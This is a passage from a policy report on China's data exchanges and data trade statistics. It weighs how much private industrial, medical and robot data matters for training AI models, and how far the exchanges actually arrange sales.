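The generated text can also come from a rival's model, as in distillation. For example, a Chinese model might learn to diagnose faults by training on the maintenance logs of a thousand wind turbines. An American company could then ask it 100,000 questions about turbine faults and train its own model on the answers. The company would get much of the model's skill without the logs, but it would not get new logs as they came in. It would also need access to the model, which it would not have if a turbine maker used the model only inside its own plants. The House committee's account of Chinese distillation suggests that rivals can copy general skills this way, but it is much less certain how well copying works for industrial skills.

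### Practice in built environments

Reinforcement learning, the main method of post-training, instead needs tasks whose results a computer can score, and these are scarce. For example, engineers build an environment from a software project with a faulty program and a set of tests, and the model tries to repair the program. Training then strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that passed the tests.

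*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, and o3, a later model that reasons step by step, had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's figures, pretraining also hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The research group Epoch AI found that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

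These comparisons use finished products, so they can't separate the effect of more tasks from that of more computing power or better methods. They do show that a developer can make large gains without any new text. Pretraining still matters because it supplies the knowledge that later training teaches the model to use. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can be used to forecast a model's strength.

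A data market could supply real data for these environments. For example, engineers could turn a warehouse's order history into a planning exercise and score the model on delivery times. But a model can practice thousands of times in one good environment, so a developer may need records from only a few warehouses, and most large economies have those.

### Medical, industrial and robot data

The best evidence that private data still matters comes from specialist data. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* found that leaving out major publishers made models worse at biomedicine, though their general knowledge held up. It also tested adding the missing sources to a model already trained on permitted text, and suggests that a developer may benefit from buying such sources late in training. This makes specialist data cheaper to use because the developer does not have to start again, but it also helps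 rivals catch up, since they can buy the same journals and add them to a finished model.

The Commission staff's case rests mainly on factory data, which is harder to judge because general scaling laws don't cover sensor readings. A developer with very little of one kind of data should gain a lot from more of it, as the table of doublings suggests, but for factory records the size of the gain and the point where it fades are unknown.

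Video of people may partly substitute for data collected by robots. According to *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026), one company reported training on more than a million hours of such video. Another group turned roughly 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of training data in a robot's format. People everywhere can record this kind of footage, so a country with fewer robots has another way to train them. However, these figures do not show how much the robots improved. Video also does not record grip force, which a robot's own sensors can.

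### Which extra data a rival can replace

The kinds of data with the best-measured gains are mostly ones that any well-funded developer can obtain:

| Extra data | Evidence of a gain | How a rival could match it |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | Loss falls about 0.008 when a ten-trillion-token corpus doubles | Crawl the same web or use public archives |
| Better-filtered text | 12-fold saving in computing power over six years, at small scale (Patel and Han) | Download the same public corpora or build better filters |
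| Scored practice tasks | Much of a 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 (Lorica) | Build its own tasks |
| Synthetic data | Good results in mathematics, programming and games, but no general figure (Villalobos and colleagues) | Generate its own |
| Medical publications | Worse biomedical results without them, at small scale | License them from the same publishers |
| Factory and robot records | Size of the gain unknown | Record its own machines, film people, simulate, or distill a model trained on the records |

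Factory and robot records are the most likely source of a lasting advantage, but they would provide one only if they improved a model in ways that video and simulation cannot, new records kept arriving, as the argument in *Two Loops* requires, and the rival lacked similar machines. An exchange would contribute to that advantage only if it sold large amounts of raw industrial records to companies that train models, and economic theory predicts that such sales will be rare.

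## Official statistics: how much data is traded in China

China's official figures support the prediction that most data sales would stay off the exchanges. They are less useful for determining whether AI developers are buying raw industrial records, because officials publish total sales and dataset counts but rarely who bought what. The trading total also needs careful interpretation, because most of it is an estimate of private sales and the rest includes deals that the exchanges did not arrange.

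### National totals for 2024

The National Data Administration estimates that organizations in China traded more than 160 billion yuan (about $24 billion) of data in 2024, over 30 percent more than in 2023, according to *China's Data Market Transaction Volume Grew by Over 30% Year-on-Year Last Year* (2025). Trade on the exchanges doubled, to more than 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) including registered transactions, according to Administration figures in *数据要素发展报告（2025年）* (2025), a yearly review by the state research institute 中国信息通信研究院 (CAICT).

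On-exchange trade was therefore about 19 percent of the total. The USCC brief gives about 20 percent for 2024 and under 5 percent for 2021. Working backward from the growth rates gives rough figures for 2023:

| Billion yuan | 2023 (implied) | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data trade | 123 | 160 | 30% |
| On-exchange, including registered deals | 15 | 30 | 100% |
| Off-exchange | 108 | 130 | 20% |

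By this calculation, exchanges accounted for 15 billion of the 37 billion yuan of new trade, or about 40 percent. That share would be good evidence that exchanges create trade if they had arranged all of those sales.

The off-exchange figure is less certain. CAICT calls off-exchange trade the main channel but says companies disclose too little about it for anyone to know the participants, prices or volumes. Only 66 listed companies mentioned data products in their 2024 annual reports. The speech-recognition company iFlytek added nearly 67.5 million yuan of purchased data to its books that year without naming the suppliers. The satellite-imaging company Geovis added 50 datasets and listed products on five exchanges, yet reported the value of its data resources as zero.

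Much of this private trade is older than the exchanges and has little to do with AI. Banks buy credit records, and companies subscribe to business databases. CNKI, a database of Chinese academic papers, sold so many yearly subscriptions that it became dominant, and in 2022 the market regulator found that it had abused that position. The national total can therefore be large even if sales of training data are very small. Data purchases by iFlytek, one of China's better-known AI companies, came to about 0.04 percent of the 2024 market.

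### How registered deals raise the on-exchange share

Because official figures count registered transactions as on-exchange, the on-exchange share can rise without any new trade. Suppose three sales take place in one month. A bank finds and buys a credit-scoring service on an exchange. A wind farm sells its maintenance logs to a software company it already knows, and one of them registers the contract afterwards. A retailer sells customer statistics to an advertising agency without registering the sale. The official on-exchange share is two in three, although the exchange brought only one buyer and seller together. If neither company had registered the wind farm's contract, the share would have been one in three, although the same three sales took place.

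The rise from under 5 percent to about 20 percent could therefore reflect more filing, more real exchange business, or both. The national statistics do not separate the two. The National Data Administration's survey rules, issued in January 2025, require each exchange to report the total value of transactions "within" the exchange, with no separate line for deals agreed elsewhere.

The exchanges' share of all data trade depends on how much of the 30 billion yuan came from registered deals, and that number is missing. If registered deals made up half, the exchanges would have arranged 15 billion yuan, or about 9 percent of all data trade; if they made up four-fifths, the exchanges would have arranged only 6 billion, or under 4 percent. Both calculations assume that reported sales were not inflated.

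A filed contract may still be useful, for example as a dated record of who sold what. But it is weak evidence that the state organizes trade that would not otherwise happen, since the parties had usually agreed on the sale before the exchange learned of it.

The same form requires exchanges to report sales of datasets separately from sales of other data products and services, and to split both by industry. These numbers would show how much raw data the exchanges sell and which industries it relates to. The summary of the 2025 results, which the financial news site GMT8 Press published in English as *National Data Resource Survey Report (2025) released*, includes neither breakdown.

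### Trading volumes at five exchanges

Individual exchanges do not publish detailed trading figures. Research institutes, trade publications and newspapers report totals from time to time, and the USCC staff collected them. Their sources often did not state whether a figure covered one year or the exchange's whole life, or whether it included registered deals. When a source was unclear, the staff labeled the figure cumulative. The table gives their figures for five of the largest exchanges, with a later one for Beijing:

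| Exchange (year opened) | Volume in 2023 | Cumulative volume |
|---|---|---|
| Guiyang (2015) | 2 billion yuan | 5 billion to August 2024 |
| Shenzhen (2022) | 5 billion yuan | None given |
| Shanghai (2021) | 1.1 billion yuan | 2.5 billion to June 2024 |
| Beijing (2021) | 2 billion yuan | 4.5 billion to June 2024; nearly 10 billion to December 2024, in registered transactions |
| Guangzhou (2022) | None given | 2.5 billion to December 2023 |

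The later figure for Beijing comes from Beijing Daily's *Beijing International Data Exchange Records Nearly CNY 10 Billion in Registered Transactions* (2025). If it measures the same thing as the earlier figure of 4.5 billion yuan, the exchange handled almost 5.5 billion yuan in the second half of 2024, more than in the previous three years combined. This is possible, since national on-exchange trade doubled that year. But the later figure counts registered transactions, according to the headline, and there is no evidence that the earlier one was counted the same way. Some of the increase may come from counting more kinds of deals, and it is impossible to tell how much from the published figures.

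Figures differ slightly even for the same exchange in the same month. The USCC table lists 5 billion yuan for Guiyang by August 2024, while the headline of a Xinhua article cited in the same brief gives 5.4 billion.

The columns cover different periods, so mixing them can produce badly wrong results. The latest numbers for each exchange add up to 5 + 5 + 2.5 + 10 + 2.5 = 25 billion yuan. Dividing this by the national figure of 30 billion for 2024 would wrongly give the five exchanges more than 80 percent of that year's on-exchange trade, because the sum includes nine years of trading in Guiyang, one year in Shenzhen, and nothing from Guangzhou after 2023. Mixing the columns can also distort rankings. Shenzhen traded two and a half times as much as Beijing in 2023, but Beijing's cumulative total to the end of 2024 is twice Shenzhen's 2023 volume.

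Only the 2023 column allows a fair comparison. The four exchanges in it traded 10.1 billion yuan, about two-thirds of the 15 billion implied for the whole country that year. The two numbers come from different sources and fit together reasonably well, so the national on-exchange total is probably about right as a count of what exchanges reported. It is unclear how much of this trading the exchanges arranged.

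### Why the 2025 growth rate does not give a 2025 total

For 2025, officials appear to have published a growth rate but no total in yuan. Xinhua reported that the value of transactions in companies' data products and services rose 39.8 percent. Applying that rate to the 160 billion yuan figure gives 224 billion yuan, but this may not be the total for 2025 because the rate and the 160 billion may not cover the same transactions.

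The two figures measure different things. The 160 billion is an estimate for the whole data market. The growth rate comes from the Administration's yearly survey, whose results 邱, in *我国数据生产总量占全球超27%*, also reported, and the survey does not cover a random sample of companies. It takes in the companies owned by the central government, some banks, the exchanges, and two groups of other companies:

- Data service companies need yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan and must spend at least 10 percent of it on developing data technology.
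- Companies outside the software and information industry need revenue of at least 100 million yuan and their own computing center, data center or private cloud storage.

Provincial data agencies list the companies that meet these conditions. Large companies that have invested heavily in data may well have increased their sales faster than other companies.

The survey's definition of a data product also includes things most people would not call data. It covers processed goods and services built on data, including online software subscriptions, so the figure can rise when a company sells more subscriptions, even if no additional datasets are traded. Companies report revenue on their survey forms, and only exchanges report transaction value, so it is not clear which answers the 39.8 percent comes from.

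The estimate for 2025 depends on which of the survey's measures is used. Companies' spending on bought data rose by only 22.36 percent that year, according to GMT8 Press. If the 2024 total grew at that rate, the 2025 total would be 196 billion yuan, 28 billion less than the other calculation gives. The difference is nearly as large as all on-exchange trade in 2024. Sales and purchases can grow at different rates because the sellers also supply government bodies and smaller companies outside the survey, and sell services that buyers may not record as data.

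Neither calculation gives a reliable total for 2025. The survey makes it likely that data sales grew that year, at least among large companies, but it doesn't show whether exchanges gained or lost share.

### How few companies buy data

Of the companies surveyed, 11.65 percent said they had bought data from an outside seller in 2025, on or off an exchange. The proportion among all Chinese companies is probably lower, because the survey leans toward large and data-heavy businesses. It would not include a shoe factory with sales of 30 million yuan and no data center, for example.

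Buying is also concentrated. More than 30 percent of companies in finance and in software and information technology bought data. The big internet platforms and centrally owned companies spent on average 60 times as much as the others. The published results do not include how many of these large companies the survey covered, but if they were only one company in 61, they would account for half of all spending.

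The companies best placed to train large models are among the platforms and software businesses, so the buyers could include the developers that the policy is meant to help. But banks buy data mostly to check customers and price loans, so a national total made up largely of their purchases would be a poor measure of the trade in training data. The published survey has no figure for spending on training data, so it doesn't show how much of the trade supports AI development.

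### Data sales beside the whole data industry

Officials often cite a far larger number, the size of the data industry. It reached 5.86 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, up 117 percent from the end of 2020, according to People's Daily's *China's data industry more than doubles in market size during 2021-2025 period* (2025). Total data trade in 2024 equaled 2.7 percent of that amount, and trade conducted through an exchange or recorded in its register equaled 0.5 percent.

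These percentages are only a guide to scale, because the industry total measures something other than data trading. Much of it is software and services. In 2025 the industry grew 15.7 percent to 6.78 trillion yuan. Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026) reports that 4.99 trillion yuan of this, or 73.6 percent, came from data-related software, including AI applications, and "data resource products", including token services. Token services are sales of AI model output, priced by the token.

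央视新闻's *中国数据产业规模超6万亿元* (2026), a state television report on the same release, quotes a government researcher who said that data products and services closely related to AI made up more than 70 percent of the industry's output. This is probably the same 73.6 percent, described differently. If so, the AI share includes a great deal of ordinary data software, as well as payments for using existing models, so it doesn't measure sales of data to train new ones.

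Data trade has grown faster than the data industry. The industry grew 117 percent over four years, or about 21 percent a year, while data trade grew more than 30 percent in 2024. Off-exchange trade grew around 20 percent, close to the industry's average, so the extra growth came from trade on exchanges. Exchanges may have generated new sales, but the difference could also come from a small error in the off-exchange figure, which is an estimate.

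### Datasets built and datasets listed

Alongside the trading figures, the government counts the high-quality datasets that it promotes for AI training. Here the numbers are impressive. The implied total for the end of 2024 comes from the growth rates in the 2025 survey:

| Date | Datasets | Total size | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 (implied) | 68,000 | 374 petabytes | 5.5 terabytes |
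| End of 2025 | 110,000 | 908 petabytes | 8.3 terabytes |
| June 2026 | 120,000 | 1,565 petabytes | 13.0 terabytes |
| August 2026 | 126,000 | 1,815 petabytes | 14.4 terabytes |

A petabyte is a thousand terabytes. In the first eight months of 2026, the number of datasets grew by about 15 percent while their total size doubled. If the existing datasets did not grow, the new ones averaged about 57 terabytes, seven times the average at the end of 2025. A few very large collections, such as video archives, could explain that average.

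Yu Ying, deputy head of the National Data Administration, said at a press conference in July 2026 that a national listing system had 1,433 datasets and 578 approved suppliers and buyers at the end of June (Zhang Rui, National Business Daily, 2026). Suppliers had therefore listed about 1.2 percent of the 120,000 datasets that had been built. The proportion may rise quickly, because the system had opened only in April. Suppliers can also offer datasets on exchanges or open-source sites. A listing is only an offer, and Yu gave no figure for datasets sold.

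It is also unclear where most of the datasets are. The 140 organizations that the Administration chose to pilot dataset building had built more than 106 petabytes by June, and the 72 leading industrial companies it chose had built more than 45 petabytes. Even if the two groups do not overlap, they account for about a tenth of the 1,565 petabytes. In forms issued in January 2025, the Administration asks data service companies how many datasets they used to develop AI models. The forms set no minimum size or quality and have no separate line for high-quality datasets. The same records could therefore appear more than once, for instance when two companies clean the same public archive.

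The counts of registered and connected data have risen even faster. A national register of public data had 700 entries in March 2025, more than 11,000 in August 2025 and nearly 300,000 by July 2026. These entries measure only the supply that government agencies report, and agencies can produce this growth by filling in forms. Officials have good reason to do so when the central government is tracking the count.

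### What 1,815 petabytes is worth as training data

The size of a dataset in petabytes says very little about its value for training, because different kinds of data take up very different amounts of space. A token of plain text takes up about four bytes, so one petabyte, or 10^15 bytes, would hold 250 trillion tokens. If all 1,815 petabytes were text, they would contain:

1,815 × 250 trillion = about 450,000 trillion tokens

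That is 1,500 times the usable human text on the entire public web, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated at 300 trillion tokens. That much text would fit into 1.2 petabytes. Nearly all of the volume in China's government-counted datasets must therefore be video, images, sensor readings and other bulky material. If even 1 percent were text, the datasets would contain 15 times the usable text of the public web, which is not credible.

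For example, the speaker in an hour-long recorded lecture says about 9,000 words, which is 11,250 tokens, or 45 kilobytes of text. A high-definition recording at 5 megabits a second takes up 2.25 gigabytes, 50,000 times as much. A sharper recording of the same lecture at 25 megabits a second takes up 11.25 gigabytes.

A model can also learn from the pictures. Suppose it looks at one frame a second and turns each frame into 250 tokens, which makes 900,000 tokens an hour. One petabyte then gives the following amounts of training material:

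| What one petabyte holds | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 250 trillion |
| High-definition video, one frame a second | 400 billion |
| Video at five times the data rate, one frame a second | 80 billion |
| Only the words spoken in the high-definition video | 5 billion |

The frame rate and tokens per frame are assumptions, and a developer who needed to follow fast movement would sample frames more often. But the spread is so wide that petabytes would be a poor measure under any reasonable choice of values. A ministry could increase its total fivefold by storing the same footage at a higher data rate. Ten trillion tokens of excellent text would add 0.04 petabytes to the official total, or about 0.002 percent.

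Bulky data can be very valuable. A robot developer might gain more from a petabyte of camera and force readings than from any amount of text, and the Commission's staff expect these records to matter most. But for robots, too, the useful measure is how many different tasks and situations the recordings cover. A thousand hours of one arm repeating the same weld would take up as much space as a thousand hours from a hundred different workshops, but would teach a model far less.

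According to the same survey, Chinese organizations used 199.48 exabytes of data for AI in 2025, of which 101.34 exabytes went to running models and about 98 to training them. The high-quality datasets totaled 908 petabytes (0.908 exabytes), less than 1 percent of the training volume. The published results do not make clear whether developers trained mostly on data outside the official category or the 98 exabytes count the same data again each time it is used in training.

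A better measure would be how much a model improves after training on the data. The Administration assesses this by combining checks on the data with trials on a benchmark model. By mid-2026 it had tested 12 datasets, containing 45.63 million records. Those 12 were one in every 10,000 of the datasets it had counted, and Yu did not give the test results.

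## Field studies of Chinese exchanges: who trades and why most firms stay away

Official totals do not identify the buyers and sellers, so researchers have examined the exchanges' rules, product lists, ownership and announced deals. They found that most traders had ties to the state, as economic theory predicts, and that some exchanges had inflated their figures.

### One sale, from listing to filing

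Suppose a city bus company wants to sell five years of passenger counts for every stop, and a software company wants to use them to train a model that predicts crowding. Provinces and exchanges write their own trading rules, so the details vary. *数据交易所的双重属性及规则建构*, by the law scholars Hou Liyang and Shi Wenyu (2026), compares many of these rules and describes the usual steps.

Both companies register with the exchange. The bus company then submits a sample of the counts, proof of where they came from and evidence that it collected them lawfully. The exchange checks that the source is legal, that the quality is acceptable and that anyone identifiable in the data gave permission. If the data passes, the exchange issues a certificate for it.

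Outside firms often do the difficult part of this review. The Shanghai exchange checks only the form of the documents and leaves the substance to other service providers. Under Shenzhen's interim registration measures (2023), outside firms examine whether the data is genuine and lawful and write a report. The Shanghai exchange also asks for a security assessment and the regulator's consent for "important data", according to the USCC brief. This legal category covers data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest.

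The exchange then looks for a buyer. The Beijing exchange lets companies join for free but charges for help finding a partner, support during the deal and delivery. He and Arcesati found that governments sometimes introduced particular sellers and buyers to the exchanges, and in some cases brokered the sale themselves.

Next, the companies agree on a price and sign a contract. Chinese policymakers lean toward pricing raw datasets by what they cost to produce, and finished products by the income they are expected to bring in. The bus company's ticket machines count passengers anyway, so pricing by production cost would give the counts a low price. For the exchange's own services, the parties can use the government's optional model contract for data intermediary services (2025) and can change its terms.

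The bus company can deliver a file, open a query interface, or use federated learning, in which the buyer's model trains on data that stays on the seller's computers. Finally, the exchange files the records of the negotiation, contract, payment and delivery. Hubei and Inner Mongolia require exchanges to keep these records for at least 20 years.

A private sale needs only the contract and the delivery. The other steps are worth paying for if they give the buyer legal certainty, but Hou and Shi stress that the exchange does not take over the parties' legal duties. If the bus company had no right to sell the counts, the software company could still face legal trouble even after paying for a review. Once the exchange has introduced the two companies, they can also avoid its fees by finishing the deal privately.

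### Who trades, and what they sell

In 2023, He and Arcesati used information published online to examine the five most developed exchanges, in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Guiyang and Guangzhou. They looked at who owned each one, how it earned money, what it listed and which deals it had brokered. The state controlled most exchanges and owned many of them outright. Most of the active sellers and buyers appeared to be state-owned companies or firms with strong government connections, although private firms were joining. USCC staff reach a similar conclusion about Guiyang, where government agencies and state-owned companies accounted for most of the data sold as of 2023.

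This evidence may overstate the state's share. Exchanges choose which deals to publicize, and a private buyer has more reason than a state company to keep its purchases quiet. The study is also early, since four of the five exchanges had opened only in 2021 or 2022. Before then, the exchanges were "empty shells", according to He and Arcesati. The Guiyang exchange traded less than 5 million yuan of data in 2020, against a target of 20 billion.

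Researchers found products on the exchanges ranging from training data for self-driving cars to company credit information. Exchanges in Beijing and Shanxi had begun to trade AI training data. But the companies that supply most of this data, such as DataTang, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek, run their own platforms where people collect and label it. A developer that needs a million labeled street scenes can order them directly from one of these companies, to its own specifications.

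More recent figures come from a trading platform in Wuhan that began pricing some data by the token in June 2026. Yan Bijie (2026) reports in *上半年，数据要素市场干了这几件大事* that it had 914 participants and 1,496 products, for uses such as underwriting insurance, timing traffic lights and managing deliveries. Customers had queried the data just over 150,000 times, or about 100 times per product. These products answer a specific question about a company or a road, which is useful to an insurer but much less so to someone training a model.

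### Padded deals and silent exchanges

In 2025 Fu and Zheng, of Fudan University in Shanghai, published an empirical study of why exchanges perform badly. They found little genuine trade, and some exchanges created the appearance of activity by "transferring" or "padding" transactions. A transferred deal is presumably one struck elsewhere and then moved onto the exchange. Padding distorts the statistics more than late registration does, because a sale registered late did take place. Padding makes official on-exchange totals too high, by an amount nobody has published.

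Fu and Zheng blame an immature market, in which data is hard to sell for much the same reasons economists give, such as that it is easy to copy and that buyers know less about it than sellers do. They give three reasons why the exchanges have not solved these problems. Some local governments set up exchanges for purposes other than meeting demand. Many exchanges have an unclear role and offer weak services. And law firms, data companies and other intermediaries already do much of the same work, so, as they put it, "data trading does not necessarily need data trading centers."

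Hou and Shi count more than 60 exchanges that still existed in early 2025. Citing Fu and Zheng, they add that many had reported little since announcing their first deal. They trace the trouble to the exchanges' legal form. An exchange is usually a company that has to earn money, yet the government also expects it to serve the public and supervise the market. It competes with data dealers, the firms that build and sell data products, while writing the rules those dealers must follow on the exchange. China bans futures exchanges from trading futures but does not ban data exchanges from trading data.

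A dealer who lists a product therefore gives samples and contract details to a possible competitor. Hou and Shi want the law to treat exchanges as gatekeepers, much as the EU's Digital Markets Act treats the largest online platforms. An exchange would have to serve all dealers on equal terms, let them sell elsewhere at other prices, and delete the original data after a deal ended. These legal arguments are based on written rules and do not establish how often exchanges have abused their position.

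### Why the large platforms keep their data

The large technology companies have the most commercially valuable data and the least reason to use an exchange. Zhang Lifeng and Tian Xiaochun (2026) compare data trading platforms with internet platforms in *数据要素价值实现的平台范式、潜在风险与治理规制* and argue that the exchanges fail because defining rights, checking quality and enforcing contracts cost too much. A large internet company avoids most of these costs by using the data within its own businesses and sharing revenue with partners, so it never has to price a dataset. Zhang and Tian warn that this arrangement also encourages monopoly.

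Hou and Shi are more critical of the same practice. They write that some large internet companies collect data on their platforms, clean it slightly and sell it as their own, while the leading ones hoard data and sell only finished products and services, which earn more.

Companies may also hesitate to describe their data to a state-owned exchange because of how the state has treated other firms. He and Arcesati recount how regulators made Ant Group share its consumer credit data with a joint venture partly owned by the central bank, and fined Didi 8 billion yuan over its collection of personal information.

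The platforms' absence matters less for AI than it seems. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all train large models, so much of their data already reaches a developer without being sold. Developers without a platform of their own lose out. An exchange could help them catch up, but only if the platforms were willing to sell.

### Separate rights to hold, use and operate data

Firms also cite legal uncertainty as a reason for staying away, which the government has more control over. In 2022 the Data Twenty Articles separated the rights to hold, use and operate data, but did not specify how a company could prove that it had them. In July 2026 the National Data Administration set out a national procedure for registering these rights in its trial *Guidelines for Data Property Rights Registration* (2026).

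A company with the right to hold data may keep data it obtained lawfully, or have someone else store it. With the right to use data, it may process and analyze the data to improve its business or to create new data. With the right to operate data, it may supply the data to others by selling, licensing, investing or pledging it. These rights are independent, and several organizations can have the same right in the same data at once. In the bus example, they might be divided like this:

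| Party | Hold | Use | Operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus company that recorded the counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software company whose contract allows training but not resale | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contractor that cleaned the counts for the bus company | No | No | No |
| Software company, for forecasts it derives from the counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row applies only if the forecasts differ substantially from the counts and are worth much more. A company that lawfully scrapes public data can register the rights to hold and use it. It can register the right to operate a product made from that data only if the product does not replace what the original site offers.

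Registration is voluntary. A registrar has three working days to accept an application and normally ten to decide on it, not counting five days of public notice. The certificate lasts up to five years and lists restrictions on the data, such as a ban on resale or export. Exchanges and other service firms must normally accept it without repeating the review or charging for it again. A private seller can therefore get much of the legal reassurance that an exchange offers and then sell off-exchange, so the reform may help the data market more than it helps the exchanges.

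A data property registration certificate proves less than a land title does. China IP Law Update's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration* (2026) noted that the April draft created no new right to enforce. Huang, Fan and Song, of Zhejiang University, have studied a separate program that registers processed data as intellectual property, and courts have already considered certificates from that program. In one case, a company copied about 200 of the 1,505 hours of speech in DataTang's registered collection. The court accepted the certificate as initial evidence that DataTang had obtained the data lawfully, but decided the case under unfair competition law and awarded 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000.

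Huang and colleagues also report a survey of 1,049 holders of these certificates in Zhejiang province, drawn at random within industries and cities, with a response rate of 93 percent. Nearly all were companies, and over 90 percent of the companies were not state-owned. Only 171 had made any commercial use of their data, mostly in their own products. Of these, 26 had licensed data, 13 had transferred it and 24 had done both in one deal, for a total of at most 63, or 6 percent of the sample. More than half of the holders would have sold their data for less than 100,000 yuan.

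This is the best evidence on private firms because it covers those that had already obtained a certificate. Most of them wanted to develop products, improve their reputation or stop others from copying them. Legal doubt cannot be the main thing keeping certified firms like these from selling.

### Selling public records through a licensed operator

The state can sell its own records without having to persuade anyone. China's government departments held more than 80 percent of the country's information in 2016, according to a figure then premier Li Keqiang cited. Under public data authorized operation, a government licenses an operator to turn such records into paid products. For instance, a city might let a local state company combine business registrations, licenses and fines into credit checks on local firms and sell them to banks.

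Agencies cannot register property rights in the records they collect in their official work. An authorized operator that makes a product from those records can register rights in the product after entering it in the separate register of public data. Utilities and public transport companies can register data from their own services, so the bus company can sell its counts.

According to the USCC staff, some governments grant one firm an exclusive license, and central officials want to encourage the use of public data without letting operators simply collect rent on it. *《2026年数字经济发展工作要点》印发* (王, 2026) reports that the Administration's priorities for 2026 include pressing local governments to set pricing rules. Shanghai's plan for its digital economy pilot zone (2026) covers pricing and revenue sharing, and the city also hopes to operate data belonging to national ministries.

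For AI developers, the form of the product matters as much as the price. An operator can more easily sell a bank an answer about one borrower, without showing the records, than supply the whole datasets that developers usually need.

### Data on balance sheets and the securities boom

Many local state companies got into data for financial reasons. The 2024 accounting rules treat data as an intangible asset if a company plans to use or license it, and as inventory if the company plans to sell it. By December 2025, 136 companies listed on mainland stock exchanges had recorded 3.8 billion yuan of data, an average of 28 million each, according to the USCC brief. Most of it was recorded as intangible assets, so the companies probably did not intend to sell it outright. By March 2026, 417 unlisted companies had also recorded data, more than 300 of them local state-owned companies.

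Local government financing vehicles were among the most active participants. Local governments set up these companies to borrow for roads, housing and other projects outside the official budget. Data gave the companies something new to pledge as income from land sales fell and Beijing limited their borrowing. In late April 2026 the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges tightened their bond requirements again, asking for a return on assets above 1 percent and positive operating cash flow, according to Caixin's *Stricter Bond Reviews Squeeze China’s Local Government Financing Vehicles* (2026).

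Investors in an ordinary asset-backed security are repaid from a pool of payments, such as those on car loans. Most data-backed securities instead relied on the credit of a borrower or guarantor. For example, a trust company might lend a financing vehicle 80 million yuan against its parking-lot records and have the loan packaged for investors. The investors would be repaid if the vehicle or its guarantor paid, even if no one ever bought the parking data. According to Caixin's *China’s Rush to Financialize Data Runs Ahead of the Market* (2026), the first widely recognized security of this kind earned a top credit rating mainly because a bank guaranteed it.

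The market grew very quickly, as figures from Caixin's *China Halts Data-Backed Securities to Curb Local Debt Arbitrage* (2026) show:

| | 2025 | 2026, to early June |
|---|---|---|
| Securities issued | 11 | 21 |
| Money raised (billion yuan) | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Applications accepted | 48 | 206 |
| Planned value of applications (billion yuan) | 101 | 414 |

Borrowers hoped to raise 414 billion yuan in five months, more than two and a half times the estimated value of all the data traded in China in 2024. On June 3, 2026, the stock exchanges told underwriters to stop filing new applications. The pause, which Caixin described as temporary, also applied to projects that had passed review but lacked final approval. Regulators feared that financing vehicles were using data to disguise debt, and a warning in April had done little to slow them.

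The boom does not show that the data was valuable. Only one security, worth 532 million yuan and issued in May 2026, relied solely on income from data, and a state-owned financial company guaranteed it. Banks are reluctant to lend against data alone because they cannot find comparable sales to value it by. Li Yongzhuo, a lawyer whom Caixin interviewed, said the underlying contradiction is that companies won't openly trade their most valuable data, while the data that does circulate tends to be worth little. Data-native technology firms, which had more useful data and easier access to money, mostly stayed out.

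### The 2026 reforms

Officials have accepted much of the criticism. At a conference in December 2025, the National Data Administration conceded that exchanges had small trading volumes and that their role was not clear enough, according to its *National Data Work Conference Calls for Accelerated Cultivation* (2026). The Administration also warned against equating opening an exchange with creating a market.

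In February 2026 the Administration and three other agencies issued a policy that in principle stops new exchanges and calls for merging or improving existing ones. Under the policy, exchanges are to concentrate on compliance and on helping the market find prices. Data circulation platforms, such as industrial internet companies and cloud providers, are to serve particular industries, and data dealers are to develop products. The Administration had already called the platforms the "main driving force" in moving data within industries, and expects them to arrange more data sharing than data sales.

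AI has a larger place in this policy than it had in the plans of 2020 and 2022. *China to boost AI-focused data trading* (Cheng, 2026) reports that officials want service companies to build training datasets with leading manufacturers and to work more closely with AI firms. Officials also encourage companies to swap data for services, orders or models. A factory might give its fault records to a developer and get a fault-detection model in return. This solves part of the pricing problem because neither side has to value the records in yuan. Such swaps are a more plausible route from factory data to better models than sales on an exchange, but they will also make trade harder to count.

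People who work for the exchanges disagree with the critics about how quickly to separate exchanges from dealers. Liu Wei, Wei Zhilin and Liu Ying (2026), in *我国数据流通服务体系研究*, accept strict separation once the market matures, with national exchanges at the top and specialized trading companies below them. Until then, they want existing exchanges to keep acting as both exchange and dealer so that the market can grow. Liu Wei works for the Shanghai exchange and Wei Zhilin for the Jiangsu one, so their employers would gain from the delay. Their argument still has some force, because an exchange that isn't allowed to seek business will struggle to attract any. Hou and Shi argue that combining the two roles makes dealers doubt an exchange's neutrality.

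### The case for the exchanges

Defenders of the exchanges point less to trading volume than to the services that have developed around trading. The USCC staff argue that firms offering compliance checks, valuation, cleaning and financing make data easier to sell, even when the sale takes place off the exchanges. Huang and colleagues report that a registration pilot in Xiamen, Fujian province, had attracted more than 30 service providers by February 2026 and supported nearly 200 products, with total sales of just over 10 million yuan. That is roughly 50,000 yuan, or $7,400, per product, which would leave little for the service providers to share. According to Fu and Zheng, lawyers and data companies offered such services before the exchanges did.

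Common standards are a stronger argument. In May 2024, 24 exchanges agreed to align how they name products, conduct transactions and protect data. Private companies have little incentive to organize this themselves. If sellers describe machine records the same way, a developer can combine data from many factories, even if it bought none of the data on an exchange. China is also promoting its standards abroad through the World Data Organization, which it launched in Beijing in early 2026 and which has more than 200 members from 40 countries. But a standard gives Chinese developers less of an advantage as other countries adopt it.

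Defenders also point to uses in traditional industries. The Administration has published 100 examples from farming, health care, transport and logistics. In Hubei, officials combined company reports, licenses and penalties into one database, which they use to process applications for new businesses faster and to improve food safety at catering firms. Officials chose these examples as successes, so they are weak evidence about the typical project. The benefit in Hubei came from government departments pooling records they already had, which did not require an exchange.

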